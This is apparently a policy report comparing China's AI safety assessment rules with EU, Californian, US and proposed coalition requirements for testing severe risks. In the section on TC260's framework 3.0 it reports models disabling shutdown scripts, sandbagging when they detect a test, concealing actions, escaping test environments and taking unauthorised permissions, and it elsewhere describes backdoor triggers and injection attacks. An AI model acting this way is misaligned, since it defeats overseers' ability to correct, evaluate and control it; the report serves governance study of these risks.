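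- Endangering national security and national interests. This surely covers biological weapons, but it is so broad that a company could fill its quota of questions without mentioning them.
- Endangering another person's physical or mental health. This is perhaps the closest in plain meaning. However, a company needs only 20 questions on it for generated content, and none among the questions to refuse. Bad medical advice or encouragement of self-harm could easily use up the 20.
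- Other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Instructions for making explosives or poisons would probably belong here. So would everything else that Chinese law forbids and the list does not name.

A conscientious company could therefore include fifty difficult questions about pathogens and nerve agents under these entries, but a company that included none could still comply. Outsiders usually cannot tell which kind of company they are dealing with, because only 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers had a published safety result for the specific model, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

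Even a conscientious company would learn only whether its model answers the questions. The method has no step for measuring dangerous capability, such as checking whether a protocol would work or how much time it would save a novice. Each answer passes or fails, so a working recipe for a nerve agent counts as one failure, the same as a crude remark about old people. This is a poor measure of severe risks, because one accurate answer could do more harm than the other 999 combined, though it makes some sense for a moderator who wants to limit the total amount of bad content.

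The method also does not require experts to try to get dangerous answers from the model. A specialist in biology or hacking might spend days looking for a way around a model's refusals, for example by pretending to be a vaccine researcher, whereas an assessor who follows the reference method samples prepared questions and records the answers. The standard gives companies some encouragement to go further, since it mentions a bank of questions that can make the model produce risky outputs as one way to improve safety during training. Companies could fill that bank with expert attacks, and some may.

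The list does not cover autonomous behaviour. Every entry describes something that training data or an answer may contain. An AI agent that copied its own weights to another server would not fail any of the three tests unless it also wrote something prohibited.

The standard sets basic requirements for every public-facing service, and most of those services don't need a test for biological weapons, so it would be unfair to call all of this a defect. But the same tests apply to services built on the largest models, which is a problem for a coalition. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the parameters, or weights, of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and *网信产业动态周报* gives their number as 2.8 trillion. A public chatbot built on such a model is tested for the same 31 risks, with the same pass marks, as a small company's image generator.

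### Checks for backdoors, attacks and updates

Some of the 2025 standard's technical security rules would also be useful in frontier safety testing. For example, companies must regularly inspect a model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. A coding model with a backdoor might write insecure software only if a certain phrase appears in the request. An attacker can create a backdoor by planting examples in the training data. Ordinary questions are unlikely to reveal it because the model behaves normally without the trigger, so a separate check is sensible.

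Companies must also monitor user input for signs of attack. The standard lists data theft, adversarial attacks and injection attacks, in which hidden instructions take over the model. After an important update, companies must reassess the model's safety in-house. This is one of the most valuable provisions for a coalition worried about old test results. But the standard does not define "important", and the rule does not require the company to file again or show anyone the result. That might partly explain why the CAC's notices record so few changes to filed services.

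The weakness is in how assessors check these duties. For backdoors, they check the company's technical plans and training records for a detection method and evidence that the company used it. For attacks, they look for monitoring systems and logs, and for updates they look for assessment records. An assessor can therefore confirm that a company searched for backdoors without learning whether the search was effective. Foreign regulators often rely on company records too, but a coalition could not treat such a check as a test of the model.

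### The warning that disappeared

China's tests once came slightly closer to covering severe risks, at least on paper. Under the general provisions of TC260's February 2024 document, providers were to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI. They were to be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This list covers most of what a coalition would worry about, and companies used the document for their filings.

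The warning about deception and weapons was in chapter 4 of the 2024 document, but assessments had to cover only chapters 5 to 8. Companies therefore did not have to report on either danger, and none of the question banks had to include them. Citing the document as evidence that China tested for these dangers overstates what it required.

CSET's translation shows that the draft national standard, which the authorities published in May 2024, replaced the warning with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final 2025 standard did not restore the warning.

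At the same time, the tests lost some formal weight. In the 2024 document, the list of 31 risks was "normative", meaning part of the requirements, and all the pass marks were in the main text. The draft moved the list and the test methods into appendices for reference. The final standard put the 90% qualified rate back into the main text but left the rest in the appendices. A few rules also became vaguer. In 2024, for example, providers had to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set the number themselves.

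Other parts became stricter. The 2024 document did not mention backdoors. The draft listed backdoor attacks only as one kind of malicious input, and the final version made regular inspection for backdoors a separate duty. The technical attacks that providers must watch for also changed from general threats to websites, such as flooding a server with traffic, to attacks on AI models. So the drafters added security requirements while leaving out the warning about long-term risks.

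The standard does not explain the omission. The drafters may have dropped the warning because it is difficult for assessors to check whether a company has paid "close attention" to self-replication. The drafters could have replaced it with a test, but in early 2024 there was little agreement anywhere on how to test for such behaviour. A loss of official interest seems less likely, because TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes preventing loss of control among its principles. However, that framework is guidance, and companies can complete a filing without passing a test based on it.

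### The industry ministry's benchmark

In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and experts to help build a second set of official tests, a benchmark for comparing the safety of models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the centre considers current frameworks inadequate for complex safety needs. The benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. 朱 (2026), in *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动*, adds that the centre is designing it around the safety needs of models in real applications.

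The benchmark will also cover 31 risks in five categories. Chen does not list them, but they are very likely the same as those in the 2025 standard, because the numbers match and the research centre helped draft the standard. If so, the ministry is developing better ways of testing for the existing risks, and the benchmark will probably not list weapons and loss of control as separate risks.

Better methods would still be useful. The plan combines human oversight with stress testing and automated fuzzing, in which software sends a model many varied inputs to find those that make it fail. The targets include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. This would partly fill the gap left by prepared questions, because a model that refuses a direct request may comply with a variation of it. The same software could also try thousands of variations of a question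 about nerve agents, but only if testers included that question.

The benchmark may not affect the filing, which a different agency, the CAC, handles. Chen describes the benchmark as a platform to help companies comply, and in July the centre was still recruiting partners.

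## What would a coalition's testing condition ask for?

The most obvious candidate coalitions do not make AI safety testing a formal condition of entry, so they offer no checklist to compare with Chinese law. WAICO, China's organisation, wants a broad membership. OpenAI's US-led forum is still a proposal. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 issued a statement but did not form a coalition. A smaller or less public arrangement might have such a condition.

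The closest thing to a testing club is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network evidently does not require its members to mandate testing, because the US government has expressly declined to do so.

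The European Union is a partial exception. Countries that join must accept its AI Act along with the rest of EU law, and the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess severe risks. But countries don't join the EU for its AI testing. Any account of what a testing condition would ask for therefore has to draw on existing rules for developers and proposals for coalitions.

### The European code of practice

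The AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The code of practice describes one way to do this. Companies don't have to follow the code, as the chairs who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter point out in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but they still have to meet the Act's requirement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

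That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess. Three match the severe risks in this comparison: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks their model could pose.

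The chapter sets demanding standards for how companies test. A model can look harmless because the tester wrote a poor prompt or gave it no tools, or because the model detected the test and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore have to do "elicitation", technical work to bring out the most a model can do. They must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about. If a terrorist group could plausibly retrain a model to stop it from refusing requests, the testers should try that too.

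The testing team needs technical skill and knowledge of the danger being tested for, for example from a doctorate or three years of relevant work. Where appropriate, it should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.

Evaluators with no financial or management ties to the company must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A company that found nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could apply often, since few people are qualified to test for bioweapons risk.

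For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows a safety margin. If it judges the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. But each company chooses its own levels, so two signatories could set quite different limits.

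The company sends the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes a badly designed test easier to spot even when the score is good. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim one. If the company later changes the model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must complete a new assessment before it releases the change.

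### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code since 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, it can demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks, and fine the company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's availability or require the company to withdraw it.

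*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights, its source code and anything else the company's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would reveal what the testers did, and it can appoint independent experts to test on its behalf. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

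The Commission does not have to use these powers on every model, though, and it describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first tool. A model could presumably go on sale in Europe without any official having tested it.

The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer with a sufficiently capable model on the European market would therefore have to assess severe risks, whatever Chinese law requires. The EU requirement would not extend to models it offers only in China.

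### California's SB 53

California adopted a lighter law in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

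The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds, use outside assessors and reduce risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

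That extent could be zero. A California Assembly analysis of a 2025 draft bill describes annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers were following their own safety protocols. But the enacted law only requires developers to explain how they approach outside assessment and to disclose whether it happened.

SB 53 also sets no minimum test or pass mark, and it does not make a release depend on state approval. A company could comply by writing a weak framework and following it. However, the law also covers models that developers use internally, which most rules on public products miss. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, normally every three months.

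### Voluntary access in Washington

The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower than either. It directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

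The order gave the agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. Developers can decline to take part without penalty. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order does not call for tests of biological weapons capability or loss of control. Its advantages are that an intelligence agency knows things about offensive hacking that a private evaluator cannot know, and that a classified test is harder for developers to train against.

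### Joint tests and the Seoul commitments

The international network has focused on testing methods. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first exercise in November 2024 to start clarifying best practices for international testing, according to Singapore AISI. A second exercise followed in February 2025. The third covered AI agents, and UK AISI lists participants from every member except the United States.

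The US remains involved in other ways. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reports that its AI centre hosted network members in December 2025 and that a preliminary consensus emerged on automated testing. This work does not clear any model for release, but a coalition would need common methods before one member could trust another's results, because two institutes can test the same model and get different answers if one gives the model better tools.

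AI companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit are now mainly of historical interest. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

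The companies' weak areas are more useful for a coalition to look at. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. SB 53 has since required large developers to follow their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues. But vague commitments are hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

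### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, made the most detailed case for tying trade to national AI rules. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each country's own regulator to deal with its companies. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Participating states agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
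2. The organisation checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
3. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.
4. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. A country may have to write these trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate.

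Sanctions usually fail because each country hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. The last step is a clever way to address this, because a country would have to change its law to avoid imposing sanctions. Trager and colleagues admit that one important market could leave and lead others to follow.

Parts of the design come from existing bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The money laundering body, the Financial Action Task Force, assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes as well as on their laws. An AI certifier that copied this approach would want evidence that Chinese regulators actually find dangerous models, as well as a good statute.

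The proposal is much less specific about testing and leaves the tests themselves to later agreement. In its example of a licensing system, the company or a third party evaluates any model above a computing threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, to see what risks it could pose. According to the proposal, governments might prefer national regulators to international inspectors because countries with leading AI companies worry about rivals using inspections to steal secrets.

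Later proposals keep the idea of conditions but vary in detail. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty and cites the certification plan. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, promotes a compact limited to cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. It argues that the major powers increasingly agree that these dangers should be tested for "by someone" before release. That may be right, but most of the disagreement is about who should do the testing.

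### Eight conditions

A coalition could draw eight conditions from these sources. Each condition needs a question that an outsider could answer from a country's rules and a sample of its test reports.

1. **Severe risks covered.** Do the rules name biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks and loss of control, and does each report give a separate result for each? An overall score, such as China's qualified rate, would not count. Manipulation is optional here, since the European code includes it but SB 53 does not.
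2. **Capability drawn out by capable testers.** Did people with relevant expertise test a version with few or no safeguards, using the tools that a serious attacker would have? The report should state their qualifications, access, methods and time. The European figure of 20 business days is a reasonable default.
3. **Models and uses in scope.** Would a company have to test a highly capable model that it only uses internally, or whose weights it publishes without running a service? The trigger should be capability, with computing power as a rough first filter. A fixed number of operations ages quickly as training methods improve, and SB 53 provides for yearly reviews of its definitions.
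4. **Timing.** Did the tests finish before the first release, including the release of weights, and before the company began to rely heavily on the model internally? An inspector can check this by comparing dates.
5. **Independence.** Did somebody without financial or management ties to the developer run the tests, or repeat the most important ones? A government institute or a private evaluator could do this.
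6. **A stated threshold with a consequence.** Did the company or regulator write down, before testing, a measurable result that would prevent release? And can an authority enforce it? A published score with no effect on the decision would fail.
7. **Retesting after changes.** Do the rules define which changes require new tests, and must the company finish those tests before it releases the change? New tools and additional training should both count if they make a model materially more capable.
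8. **Results shared with other members.** Does each member receive the list of tests, the results and the decision for every model in scope? Members could keep weights, attack methods and hazardous biological details to themselves.

Sharing test results has the weakest basis in existing law. Developers send full reports to the AI Office under the European code and publish summaries under SB 53, while the American tests are classified. None of the three requires a government to share results routinely with foreign partners. But a coalition could hardly do without this condition, since its members want assurance about one another. The shared incident reports in the 21-country statement would be a start.

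### Where the instruments disagree

The instruments differ most on whether testing must be compulsory and how much the state must do.

| Instrument | Must developers test? | Who tests? | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for the most advanced models | The developer, usually with outside evaluators. The Commission may also test | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | They must publish and follow a framework for assessing risk | Mainly the developer | Not through a safety approval |
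| US order of June 2026 | No | The federal government, if the developer agrees | No |
| Trager and colleagues' licensing example | Yes, above a computing threshold | The developer or a third party | Yes, through licensing |

A coalition has good reason to want mandatory testing, because a company can withdraw from voluntary testing just when its model becomes dangerous or its competitors get ahead, leaving other members with nothing to rely on. The White House objects that burdensome regulation would slow American companies down. A better argument for voluntary testing is that a company may give a government earlier and more candid access if it doesn't fear that the results will block its product.

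Whether the state does the testing itself seems less important. Governments have classified knowledge and no product to sell, but many would struggle to hire enough specialists, and official testers may go easy on a national champion. The NSA is independent of OpenAI, but its tests would not fully reassure China. Nor would a Chinese government laboratory's tests of DeepSeek fully reassure the United States, even if the laboratory were independent of the company. A sensible condition would require testers to be independent of the developer and let members ask for a second test by a tester in another country.

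### Strict and loose readings

If a coalition's founding text said only that members must "require safety testing of advanced AI before release", China could claim to comply already, because public-facing services must pass its assessment before launch. The United States would have trouble meeting the same condition because its federal testing is voluntary. It could point to California's SB 53, but the coalition would then have to decide whether a state law counts as a national requirement.

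Under a strict reading, a country would need to meet all eight conditions in binding rules. China's assessment would fail the first, because the 31 risks in the 2025 standard do not include weapons or loss of control. The United States would also fail, and even the EU would fall short on sharing results, so a coalition that applied the strict reading from the start might have no members.

A third possibility is to be strict about what the tests cover but lenient about whether the law requires them. The United States would get some credit for its cyber tests. Whether China met the condition would depend on its newer guidance and on what its developers do voluntarily, and the filing would hardly matter.

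The filing is strong evidence that China meets the condition if the coalition gives most weight to the word "require", but weak evidence if it gives most weight to "safety". Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", both sides could easily sign the same sentence while meaning different things. Founders could avoid this by writing the list of severe risks into the text and giving every member, themselves included, a few years to meet the other conditions. Trager and colleagues similarly suggest giving countries some lead time before they have to adopt trade restrictions.

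## Do China's other measures cover severe risks?

Outside the filing, Chinese officials, companies and researchers have produced several documents on severe risks, most since September 2024. These documents describe the dangers much better than the 2025 standard does, but none of those now in force appears to require a developer to test a frontier model for severe risks and show the state the results.

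| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Must they test for severe risks? | Does the state see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No, it is guidance | No, but it recommends evaluation | Only if a regulator decides to check |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | To some extent, as government policy | No known requirement | No known reporting duty |
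| Commitments by 17 companies (December 2024) | Only through their own promise | They promise to test, but choose how | No reporting duty |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (February 2025) | No | No | No reporting duty |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's framework (July 2025) | Only if they adopt it | Yes, if they adopt it | No reporting duty |
| National AI law and lifecycle safety standards (planned) | Not yet | Undecided | Undecided |

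The AI Safety Governance Framework deserves the most attention, because TC260 also wrote the 2025 standard and could turn its own advice into tests.

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

TC260 published the framework's first version on 9 September 2024. SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from a European project on Chinese standards, says the framework is meant to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. The first version already covered loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a passage in which TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

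Only four months earlier, the draft national standard had dropped TC260's older warning about deception, self-copying and weapons. The document companies used for their filings therefore no longer covered these dangers, while a voluntary one covered some of them. The drafters may simply have wanted to keep testable rules separate from long-term concerns.

Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that research organisations and leading companies helped to draft it. Sheehan and Singer found that it covered catastrophic risks in more depth, including the danger that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 recommended keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data, but the 2025 standard has no such rule.

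For loss of control, version 2.0 suggested circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations. It offered much less against the risks of open-weight models. TC260 accepted that criminals could use these models to train malicious ones, but its only countermeasure was to better assess how flaws spread from a base model to other products. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, and such assessment would do little about a criminal who removes the safeguards on purpose.

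TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the CAC guided the work and one of its technical centres took part. In the preface, TC260 points to signs that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether AI could develop faster than people can foresee and control. It also calls for research into shared rules for catastrophic AI risks. This call does not set a rule, but the 2025 standard contains nothing similar.

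### Deception, unauthorised access and cyberattacks

Version 3.0 treats some severe risks as defects in the model itself. TC260 writes that a model trying to complete a task may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide what it can do or refuse a user's instructions. It gives three examples from industry reports:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
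- Some recognised that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, in order to get a better evaluation.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and hacked into real systems outside.

TC260 accepts that such behaviour calls the validity of safety evaluations into question, but the problem is more serious for its own 2025 standard than it acknowledges. None of the standard's three tests of answers includes a check on whether the model has recognised the test, so a model that behaved well only when tested could pass them all.

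TC260's treatment of cyberattacks is also fairly detailed. It warns that people with little skill can now order a complex attack in ordinary language, and that defences based on fixed rules and known samples will fail against attacks that adapt. It also describes an agent that starts with a legitimate task, exceeds its limits, then plans and carries out an attack by itself, which in a severe case could cause widespread damage without warning. It notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks in research and tests.

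These passages would fit in the European code of practice, but a Western-led coalition would find other parts of the framework much harder to accept. Under supply-chain security, TC260 lists the risk that countries will use export controls to cut off chips, software and services. Trager and colleagues' plan would penalize uncertified countries mainly by refusing them advanced chips, which is an AI security risk by TC260's definition.

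### Risk grading, agents and evaluation

TC260 wants regulators and companies to grade risks by where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and to match precautions to the grade. An appendix sets out the grading principles. The level of intelligence is the most interesting factor for a coalition because it is close to the capability trigger that the filing lacks. But a grade that also depends on scale of use might be too low for a very capable model that only its developer's staff can use.

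Version 2.0 used much the same factors. Sheehan and Singer considered the scheme high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". They report that ten days after Version 2.0's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. A finished standard that attached specific tests to the highest grades would be much more useful to a coalition than the appendix.

The appendix on agents is three times as long, at nine pages in the Chinese text, and provides a framework for managing their risks. In the main text, TC260 sorts those risks into four groups:

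- **Identity and permissions.** An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its credentials.
- **Reasoning and planning.** An agent misunderstands its task, or somebody hijacks its goal.
- **Use of tools.** An attacker tampers with a tool or with the data it returns.
- **Memory.** An agent stores false or sensitive information and later acts on it or leaks it.

Most of this is ordinary computer security, which companies have commercial reasons to deal with anyway. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that a separate 90-page TC260 report on agents also concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised tool use, although the report's proposed limits on autonomy suggest some concern about loss of control. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, is one of the best English-language sources on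 these measures, but it also co-wrote one of them.

Li Yangchun works at the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft the framework. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), he describes a sensible evaluation system for version 3.0, in which companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results and regulators would carry out spot checks. Testers would also change the content and scenarios of their tests as the technology develops. The spot checks would let the state see some results, but his account doesn't commit regulators to checking every frontier model.

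Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's own technical centre, told the same broadcaster that China still needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If regular tests for these familiar problems are not yet in place, routine tests for loss of control are probably further off.

### How much does guidance count?

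Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may follow it when overseeing AI products. This is plausible because the CAC both guides the framework and decides on filings. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has held back from issuing new binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

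China can also turn guidance into binding standards quickly. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary standards only four months after version 1.0, and they expect China to move much faster than the United States did with its voluntary framework. But the finished standards they mention cover the labelling of AI-generated content. TC260 also had a good opportunity to add tests for weapons or loss of control to the 2025 standard, which it completed after version 1.0, but it did not add them.

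So far, China has acted much more slowly on severe risks than on content. The planned mandatory standard on agent security might change this if its drafters borrow from the passages on deception and unauthorised access as well as those on permissions and memory.

### The guidelines on agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, called "implementation opinions" in a translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics. They are meant to both promote and regulate the use of agents, and they serve the government's "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy.

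The guidelines are closer to binding than TC260's framework because the government itself issued them. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

But Chinese agencies generally use such opinions to set policy, and leave precise duties and penalties to regulations. A duty to improve is also difficult to enforce unless it specifies the level a developer must reach. The Straits Times mentions no required test for dangerous capabilities and no duty to send results to the CAC. It adds that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, so these assessments are optional.

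A user with the final say may be able to stop an agent before it deletes the wrong files. That safeguard is much weaker against an agent that hides its actions, a behavior TC260 described four months later.

### Company promises and a research framework

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, endorsed AI safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. The commitments include creating safety teams, being open about what their models can do, and testing the models before release. The tests include red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

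This resembles what Western companies promised at the Seoul summit and has the same flaw. Each company decides which dangers to look for and what result would be bad enough to delay a release. The commitments also don't give regulators a right to the results. California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem, but China has no equivalent law.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of existing bodies, such as universities and research institutes. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so it does not fill the role of the missing testing authority. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), leading Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It would be more useful to a coalition as a contact for joint research. Some of its members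 have the staff to run serious tests, which many governments do not.

The most complete Chinese testing scheme comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI. They published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, as well as loss of control. A developer that adopted it would:

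1. identify the severe risks that its model might create;
2. set "red lines" for outcomes it must not allow, and "yellow lines" that give early warning;
3. test the model against those lines;
4. deploy it normally in the green zone, with stronger safeguards in the yellow zone, and suspend deployment or development in the red zone.

This is close in design to what a coalition would want, because it names the dangers and connects results to decisions. Shanghai AI Lab has also applied it to real models, so China has people who can do such work. But no law requires companies to use it, and the two organisations have no power to stop a release.

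Some Chinese companies have taken further steps of their own. Concordia AI's briefs from September and October 2026 cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and new limits on Kimi's use for cyberattacks. A coalition could reasonably welcome these steps without counting any of them as a legal requirement.

### The planned AI law

China still has no national AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. By late 2025 lawmakers no longer treated it as urgent, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. They worked through existing laws instead. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes it as mainly a policy signal that created no new binding duties for AI developers.

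Chinese officials committed more firmly to AI legislation in 2026. In March the justice minister promised faster research on it. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said that China would speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law. He also promised laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports these plans but gives no draft text or date.

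The phrase "whole life cycle" could matter a great deal because a life cycle starts with development, whereas the filing applies when a company offers a service to the public. A standard that covered development could apply to models that a company uses only in-house, and perhaps also to those whose weights it publishes without running a service. But Wang's statement is equally consistent with a standard that just extends the existing rules on training data and content to a few more stages.

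Legal scholars have written several draft laws, and some of their ideas go well beyond current policy. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of the drafting groups, argues in an essay summarised by Concordia AI that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, so his proposal is not a reliable guide to what any eventual law would contain.

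### Adding AI to the emergency-response system

China could also address severe AI risks through the system it uses for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. The system's four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already mentions AI safety, but it does not specify what AI risks officials should look for or when they should act.

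In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), James Zhang and colleagues suggest filling this gap by borrowing from the frontier safety policies of Western AI companies. Under these policies, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities before deployment and plans in advance what it will do at each level. The tests would belong to the prevention phase, and a dangerous result would serve as the warning. For example, if a developer found that its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have to tighten its security and safeguards before release.

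The idea has a practical advantage over a new licensing scheme, because Chinese officials already know how emergency plans work and who has to report to whom. It could also give the state test results, which the voluntary measures do not. But emergency systems are mostly good at responding to visible events, such as floods. A model could become able to help make a weapon without any visible sign, and its developer may be reluctant to report that as an emergency.

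Existing practice has not gone this far. TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergency response explains how to classify, grade and handle security incidents, but Concordia AI notes that it does not explicitly address frontier risks. On 6 November 2026, China's legislature amended the Emergency Response Law in a single decision that changed 15 laws. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) does not connect the amendment with AI, so it would be rash to treat it as adoption of the proposal. At the same session, lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish WAICO.

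### How seriously does Beijing take loss of control?

The strongest evidence of concern about severe risks comes from China's top leaders. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that Premier Li Qiang had made the same point at an earlier conference. Preventing loss of control has also been one of the framework's principles since version 2.0.

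The Communist Party also has a plausible motive to guard against loss of control. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would be beyond the Party's control too, and a party that monitors chatbots for political errors is unlikely to accept that.

The best-known counterevidence is a report published on 24 November 2025 by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control of a very advanced AI a "medium-low priority", below data leaks by chatbots in some industries, which it rated medium. Concordia AI explains that CAICT considered the harm from loss of control very severe but unlikely in the near term, and that CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

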